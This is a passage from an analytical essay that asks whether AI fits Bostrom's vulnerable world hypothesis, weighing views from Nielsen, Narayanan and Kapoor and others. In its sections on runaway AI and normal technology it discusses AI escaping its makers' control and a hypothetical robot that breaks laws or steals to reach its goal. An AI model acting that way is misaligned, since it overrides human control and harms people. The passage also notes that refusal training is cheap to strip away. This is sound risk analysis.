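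He therefore presents the vulnerable world hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against other reasons that his paper doesn't assess. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The comparison can go either way. Suppose universal surveillance would lower the chance of a devastating attack this century from 5% to 1%, but raise the chance of a permanent global tyranny from 1% to 6%. If the two outcomes were equally bad, surveillance would make the world worse off. If the chance of devastation without surveillance were 50%, the same increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

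On present evidence, AI-enabled cyberattacks don't come close to justifying the Panopticon. The known attacks are thousands of times too small or too few, and less drastic measures such as faster repairs, divided networks and manual controls could be used much more. Bostrom suggests that efforts to stabilise civilisation might sensibly begin with partial solutions in the areas where black balls seem most likely. His examples are mostly biological, including background checks for laboratory staff and better tracking of key materials, and none requires people to wear cameras.

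## Is AI a black ball, a way of finding black balls, or an ordinary dual-use technology?

Two people can agree on every test result so far and still disagree about what kind of danger AI is. AI has several roles in Bostrom's 2019 paper. It analyses the recordings in his surveillance system, it is one of the advances that threaten nuclear deterrence, and in a note it is a technology that competitors race recklessly to develop. Other writers have based their case on one role or another. Six answers are worth considering, and some of them could be true together.

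### An expert for everyone

The most direct answer is that AI is itself a Type-1 vulnerability, because it gives anyone who can use it the skills of an expert attacker. Amodei comes closest to this view when he warns that a model could give a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained virologist. The weapon in the "easy nukes" scenario is itself simple, whereas an attack made with AI is still complicated but easy for the user, because the software handles the complicated part.

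AI's breadth strengthens the case. A general model can help in every field it has learned, whereas a shortcut to nuclear explosions would give people only one weapon. Suppose each of ten fields has an independent 5% chance of containing an easy route to devastation that expert help could open. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. A developer would have to guard all ten fields, because an attacker would need only one such route.

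The best objection is that greater skill does not necessarily mean greater destruction. AI has made hacking much easier, but the damage is usually repairable. Nobody has shown that AI makes it much easier for a novice to produce a pathogen that could kill millions. So far, there is no field in which AI has clearly made catastrophic harm easy to cause.

Supporters can fairly reply that this describes late 2026 and may not last. The only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and hacking could do more harm if it damaged equipment that takes years to replace. But their claim is then a forecast, and they should be able to say which step of which attack AI will make easy next, because a general rise in ability doesn't remove every obstacle.

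### Recipes for ruin

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) asks whether the universe contains "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make and deploy, yet could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it (a far higher threshold than Bostrom's 15%). Nobody knows of one. He worries that artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task, would find such recipes quickly if they exist. On this view, AI is more like a much faster way of drawing balls than a black ball itself.

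By speeding up discovery, AI could raise the chance of finding a recipe for ruin even if no single discovery became more dangerous. Suppose one major discovery in 10,000 is such a recipe. If people make 100 major discoveries in a decade, the chance of finding at least one recipe is about 1%. If AI raises the number to 10,000, the chance is about 63%. This rough calculation leaves out the protective discoveries, which AI would also multiply.

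Nielsen offers candidates to show that the idea isn't absurd. One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, which some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise. Another is a simple nuclear weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a design so simple he didn't want to describe it. At least two people later worked out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because fissile material was still too hard to get.

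Nielsen thinks that training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests can't work for long, because a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. "Understand reality as well as possible" is a clear goal for a developer, but people will always disagree about which truths a system should withhold. Armed forces, for example, are unlikely to accept the limits of a consumer product. Limits are also easy to remove. Kevin Esvelt's group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

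This leads Nielsen to an unpopular conclusion about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. He argues that much of it increases the danger, because better-behaved systems sell better and so bring superintelligence closer. He gives the example of a training method based on human ratings, which made ChatGPT much more polite and helped it succeed. That success helped start a race. If its owner wanted a recipe for ruin, an obedient superintelligence could still find one. Nielsen admits that his claim about alignment is very strong and says he hopes he is wrong.

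Nielsen also gives what he considers the best sceptical reply, which is that society has usually let innovation go ahead and fixed problems as they appeared, as it did with the hole in the ozone layer, and that it would have superintelligent help with the next ones. He agrees that this will work well in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep up over a longer period, because a new danger may arrive all at once and some simple weapons are very hard to defend against.

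The mirror-bacteria case supports both sides. Scientists who had been pursuing parts of the research needed to make mirror bacteria recognised the danger, published a warning and publicly gave up the work before anyone had made the organism. But they were a small community of specialists, and it would be much harder to persuade everyone with access to a superintelligent assistant to give up dangerous work.

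Nielsen's argument depends on two unproven claims, that recipes for ruin exist and that developers will build a system able to find them. He assumes the second for the sake of argument. He compares the debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions from different simple models, and adequate models were still decades away. His argument is therefore a good reason to take fast automated discovery seriously, but it provides little evidence about the danger from a model like Astra. Even after a system found a recipe, someone would still have to make what it describes, and laboratory work may stay slow when ideas are plentiful.

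### The race

A Type-2a vulnerability doesn't require malice or a large number of people able to cause a catastrophe. In a note, Bostrom gives the example of an AI developer that launches its system too early because it fears losing its lead.

He develops the idea through an altered history of the Manhattan Project. Suppose careful calculations had shown a 1% chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and that it would take ten more years to be sure. The scientists would have wanted to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler might not wait, and they might have decided that a 1% risk to the world was better than a German monopoly on the bomb. Both sides would have had a reason to risk a catastrophe that neither wanted.

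The same reasoning applies to two AI developers. Suppose each thinks that its own launch carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and that its rival's would carry 20%. If a developer waits, and there is a 50% chance that the rival will launch, it faces a 10% risk. If launching first would stop the rival, launching looks safer, and it does so whenever the developer thinks the rival is more than 25% likely to launch. Both developers can reason this way, because each believes it is more careful than the other. Yet both would be better off if they both waited until the risk fell to 1%.

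Bostrom points to a second way AI could create a Type-2a vulnerability, which doesn't require superintelligence. He cites research on how advances in sensors, data processing, drones and AI are starting to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals. If AI helped a state find all of its enemy's missiles, a "safe first strike" would become more feasible. In this case, AI would only change the incentive to use a destructive technology that is already 80 years old.

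The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor play down the AI race in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies in many industries, including steamboats, meatpacking and mining, have competed by cutting corners on safety, and these races ended once regulators made companies pay for the harm they caused. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Uber, which was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor see no strong reason for a race between countries either, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They note that nuclear weapons led to an arms race but nuclear power did not.

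Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are persuasive for ordinary accidents but fit Bostrom's case less well. Regulators could learn from steamboat explosions because society survived them and could write new rules. If the first accident devastated civilisation, nobody could apply its lessons in time, and the damage would cross national borders. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so they don't address the threat to nuclear deterrence. Their best remaining point is that dangerous systems may first fail in small but harmful ways, giving companies and regulators a chance to act.

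### Would a patient world make the same mistake?

An AI system that escaped its makers' control and devastated civilisation would be a doubtful fit for Bostrom's Type-0, even though it would look like an accident. Bostrom describes Type-0 as a limiting case of Type-1 in which no ill-intentioned people are needed, but he also requires that the disaster come from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. Applying this condition means asking whether the developers would still have gone ahead if they could all have trusted one another to wait.

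A case is Type-0 if developers would have gone ahead without fearing a rival, and a hidden flaw then made disaster the default outcome. It is Type-2a if they went ahead only because they feared a rival, even if the disaster was accidental. Bostrom therefore treats his Manhattan Project story as an unclear example of Type-0, and adds a second example in which a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter.

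Many researchers have publicly warned that advanced AI might escape control, so the general risk is known. A particular flaw could still be hidden. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew it was dangerous and still misjudged how its lithium would react. But developers who know such flaws are possible would presumably spend longer looking for them if they weren't racing, so a launch without that search would suggest that the race was to blame.

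Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system acts against its makers' intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. The comparison is meant to calm fears, but it also makes Type-0 less likely, because if research can settle whether a system is safe, launching it before anyone has done the research is a choice.

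A patient world might still decide to launch. Under what Bostrom calls the bleeding world hypothesis, the world loses a great deal of value for every year that a beneficial technology is delayed. For example, people who are ageing or ill now may die before better medicine arrives. A well-coordinated humanity that cared mainly about people already alive could therefore accept some risk to get superintelligence sooner. If it badly underestimated that risk, the result would be a true Type-0 disaster.

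Nielsen thinks debates about AI escaping human control get too much attention. He finds the scenario plausible, but treats it as one case of the wider problem of too much destructive power in the world, whoever or whatever wields it. People who can't believe it would happen often dismiss AI risk altogether, he says, although an AI that obeyed the wrong person could do the same damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the scenario mainly because they think organisations give a system power only after it has behaved well in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. This is sound advice, but it is less reliable as a prediction of what organisations will do. Two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff received a warning but let the tests continue.

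### A normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, comparable to earlier general-purpose ones, and expect people to stay in control of how it is used. They accept that criminals and terrorists will use it, and argue that the main defences belong "downstream" of the model, where attacks do damage.

Their reason is that harm depends on context a model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Attackers can also combine many innocent pieces of work and keep the whole plan only in their own software, as the spies who misused Claude in 2025 did. A model that refused every request of this kind would be useless to honest customers. But email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

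They apply the same logic to biology. Terrorists will probably use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk. Controls on dangerous materials and equipment protect against attackers whether they learned from a model or a library.

Kapoor and Narayanan clarify their argument in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Much of their original case was about how slowly technology spreads through the economy, as companies redesign jobs and deal with regulators. Thompson accepted that part but doubted that it made AI safe. They answer that their view of misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence, and on society's willingness to invest in resilience. It never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to go through that process.

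This makes the label "normal" less reassuring than it sounds. In 2025 they wrote that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders, but in the later essay they allow that AI might upset the balance, as internet worms once did, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the transition to be smooth, and they say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

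Society recovered from the computer worms through better browsers and operating systems, rewards for reporting flaws, and faster patching. But it had time to learn because each attack did limited harm. Learning the same way from a pathogen that killed a tenth of the people it infected would involve far more harm, even if it eventually worked. The history is therefore good evidence about hacking but much weaker evidence about biology.

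Thompson also objects that AI develops abilities its makers didn't expect, so lessons from earlier technologies may not carry over. Jumps in ability like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview give this objection some force. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that surprises are a reason to prefer resilience, since a hospital that can run without its computers is safer whatever the next model can do. *AI is not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't show that its argument is wrong.

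The harder problem is getting anyone to build the downstream defences. If a hospital takes more than a year to install a fix, its patients remain unprotected all that time even though the fix exists. The normal-technology view is more convincing as advice on where to spend money than as a prediction that the money will be spent in time.

### AI as the remedy

The most hopeful answer is that AI will close more vulnerabilities than it opens, either by strengthening defence or by helping the authorities to stop attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a moderate version of the view that AI will strengthen defence, in which it finds flaws, screens orders for synthetic DNA and spots coordinated propaganda. They warn that a model trained to be useless for finding flaws would be useless to defenders too, while determined attackers could train their own. Bostrom's surveillance system would use AI to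 help the authorities, since only software could watch billions of recordings at once.

Nielsen offers an appealing comparison with fire. Societies make buildings safe through materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades, rather than trying to make matches that can't start a dangerous fire. In the United States, this cost more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, nearly 2% of national output. He mentions two speculative equivalents for disease. One is a wearable device that detects a threat and adjusts the wearer's immune response. The other is securing ordinary buildings against airborne pathogens, an idea prompted by the half-joking observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco.

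The comparison also shows how much work the remedy would take, since most of the spending on fire safety goes on physical things and routine labour, which a clever design doesn't supply. Nielsen doubts that defence will keep pace without a deliberate effort, because institutions can't organise a response by the whole of society as fast as AI can make discoveries. He adds that markets provide safety when customers can see the danger and suffer from it directly, as with aircraft. They do much worse when the harm is delayed or falls on third parties, as with asbestos or air pollution, and he expects many of AI's dangers to be of that kind.

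AI used for enforcement has the opposite problem, because a government might adopt it too readily. Nielsen notes that surveillance has been important wherever people have made something dangerous safer, including fire, aviation and nuclear power. But it also gives power to the people who run it. He hopes for systems designed to limit that power, such as encrypted screening that checks a DNA order without revealing it, but says nobody yet understands how to do this in general. Until someone does, a tool that closes a Type-1 vulnerability could give whoever controls it unchecked power over other people.

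### Can a general-purpose technology be one ball?

In the urn metaphor, each invention is a ball of one colour. AI is hard to fit into that picture because people may use the same model to repair a browser and to break into a company. Its colour also changes after the ball is drawn, because new models can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

Bostrom acknowledges that the urn metaphor has limits and suggests some changes. The urn should be a long tube, because some inventions have to come before others, and a crowd of people grabbing for gold and glory should replace the single careful hand. These changes improve the metaphor, but it still treats danger as a property of individual balls.

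Danger often comes from combining technologies. Nielsen observes that several moderately worrying discoveries can add up to something much worse, as they did in the history of nuclear weapons. The number of combinations grows faster than the number of inventions: doubling the number of technologies from 20 to 40 raises the number of possible pairs from 190 to 780. A general tool like AI can be combined with nearly any other technology.

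"Easy nukes" has the same feature. Nobody would call the battery in that bomb a black ball, because batteries had been around for more than a century without doing such harm. People would blame the idea of how to arrange the parts, because it arrived last. Suppose that in ten years a catastrophe required an AI model, a cheap DNA-writing machine and a published genome. If the machine came last, people might call it the black ball and see AI as an ordinary earlier technology, like the battery, even though removing any one of the three would prevent the catastrophe.

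Bostrom's exact statement of the hypothesis avoids this trouble because it refers to "a set of capabilities" rather than a single invention. AI therefore doesn't have to be a ball itself. We need only ask whether it completes a dangerous set, and which member of that set would be easiest to control. For nuclear weapons, that has been fissile material. For a biological attack, it may be synthetic DNA. Nothing comparable stands out for cyberattack, which is one reason controls on the models themselves attract so much attention.

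Nielsen rejects the urn metaphor's implication that somebody will eventually draw every ball. He argues that the number of possible technologies grows so quickly with each advance that people will never invent most of them, so it matters which ones they look for. Instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true, he would ask "how vulnerable is the world?" In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, biotechnology had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of much smaller groups. Asking how vulnerable the world is makes it possible to describe growing danger even if the world has not crossed a particular threshold.

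### How likely is "extremely likely"?

A technology with a 10% chance of devastating civilisation would not be a black ball by Bostrom's definition. It would still be among the worst things ever invented, with an expected toll of at least 120 million deaths if the devastation killed 15% of humanity. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) is named after the principle that the greater the potential damage, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. By that principle, a 10% risk justifies attention and precautions. But it is still not "extremely likely", and treating it as if it were would exaggerate the case for drastic remedies.

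Bostrom's types of vulnerability differ in how likely devastation must be. Type-1 requires that it be extremely likely, and Type-0 that it be the default outcome. Type-2a requires only that powerful actors be able to cause devastation and have an incentive to do so. He counts the gamble with the atmosphere as a version of Type-2a, although it has only a 1% chance of destroying the world. Calling the AI race a Type-2a vulnerability may therefore be a much weaker claim than calling AI a Type-1 vulnerability.

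Repeated gambles can connect the two standards. If developers took a 5% risk with each of 20 successive systems, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 64%. The definition sets no time limit, so nearly any lasting danger would eventually qualify if nothing else changed. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of devastation each year becomes a 95% chance over 3,000 years. Bostrom can't mean that, since he expects civilisation to fall "within a few years" in his bio-doom scenario. A claim that AI is a black ball therefore needs a time limit. A few decades seems reasonable, because defences and institutions will change a great deal over a longer period.

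Narayanan and Kapoor raise a deeper doubt about whether anyone can put a meaningful probability on these events. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, and poker players can calculate odds from the deck, but for AI catastrophe there is no record of similar cases and no precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust a figure like 12%, but it is as much a reason to doubt confident reassurance as alarm. People can still measure the things that affect the probability, such as how many novices can complete a task.

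### What survival shows

No invention has yet destroyed the civilisation that made it, and sceptics reasonably ask why the next one should. That question is hard to answer from survival alone, because people have drawn very different conclusions from the same nuclear history. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that put the chance of avoiding a nuclear war between the superpowers below 50%. President Kennedy put the risk during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, hold that the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

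Survival is still evidence that the risk is low, though it may be weak evidence. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war since 1945 was either 1% or 0.1%, and that the two seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving 81 years is 44% at the 1% risk and 92% at the 0.1% risk. Having survived, we should now think 0.1% about twice as likely as 1%. That is a real change, but it falls far short of ruling out the 1% risk. Nielsen accuses people who think the nuclear threat is over of mistaking a pause for an end.

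The historical record is also subject to a selection effect, because people can only examine it if no catastrophe has killed everyone. This matters a lot for estimating the risk of extinction, but much less for Bostrom's threshold. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave billions of survivors, so it is informative that no invention has caused one in modern times.

It mostly covers inventions that people found slowly and without AI. The record for capable AI is very short, with only about eight months between the first complete takeover of AISI's test network, in April 2026, and the Zero Energy results. If the yearly risk of devastation were 1%, the chance of getting through eight months without it would be more than 99%. So the lack of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about a risk of that size, although it is evidence against the claim that such models would cause disaster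 at once.

### Where the six answers part

The six answers make different assumptions about how much harm an attack or accident can do, how many people can cause it, how fast defence is, and what motive is required.

| Answer | Harm per event | Capable actors | Speed of defence | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a Type-1 vulnerability | Extreme, or moderate and repeated very often | A great many | Too slow | Rare malice is enough |
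| AI finds recipes for ruin | Extreme, from a technology not yet discovered | Few at first, then many | Slower than discovery | Rare malice or a desire for power |
| AI race (Type-2a) | Extreme | A few developers or states | Safety work takes longer than rivals will wait | Ordinary fear of falling behind |
| Runaway AI as Type-0 | Extreme | One developer is enough | Too late once the flaw appears | None |
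| AI is a normal technology | Usually limited | Many | Fast enough if society invests | Malice exists, but defences can contain it |
| AI closes vulnerabilities | Possibly extreme without protection | Possibly many | Faster than attack, or police intervene first | Malice exists, but attackers fail or get caught |

Most of these disagreements are about facts. A new laboratory trial could show whether current models help novices make a virus, which would support or weaken the first answer. How long hospitals take to install fixes is relevant to the fifth and sixth, and whether developers slow down when their rivals do is evidence about the race. Nielsen's recipes are the hardest to test, because even a long search can't prove that none exist, and finding one would be dangerous.

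Other disagreements are about words. Nielsen and someone who calls AI a black ball could expect the same events and disagree only about whether to blame AI or what it found. They could also agree that the risk is 10% but disagree about whether that is high enough to call AI a black ball.

Some choices of definition have practical consequences. If a runaway system would be a Type-2a disaster, an agreement that let every developer wait might prevent it. If it would be Type-0, developers would go ahead even with such an agreement, and only better research could warn them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a similar conflict over open models. Making AI widely available strengthens society if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if superintelligence is possible. They doubt that a compromise would work and recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such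 as early warning systems and whistleblower protection.
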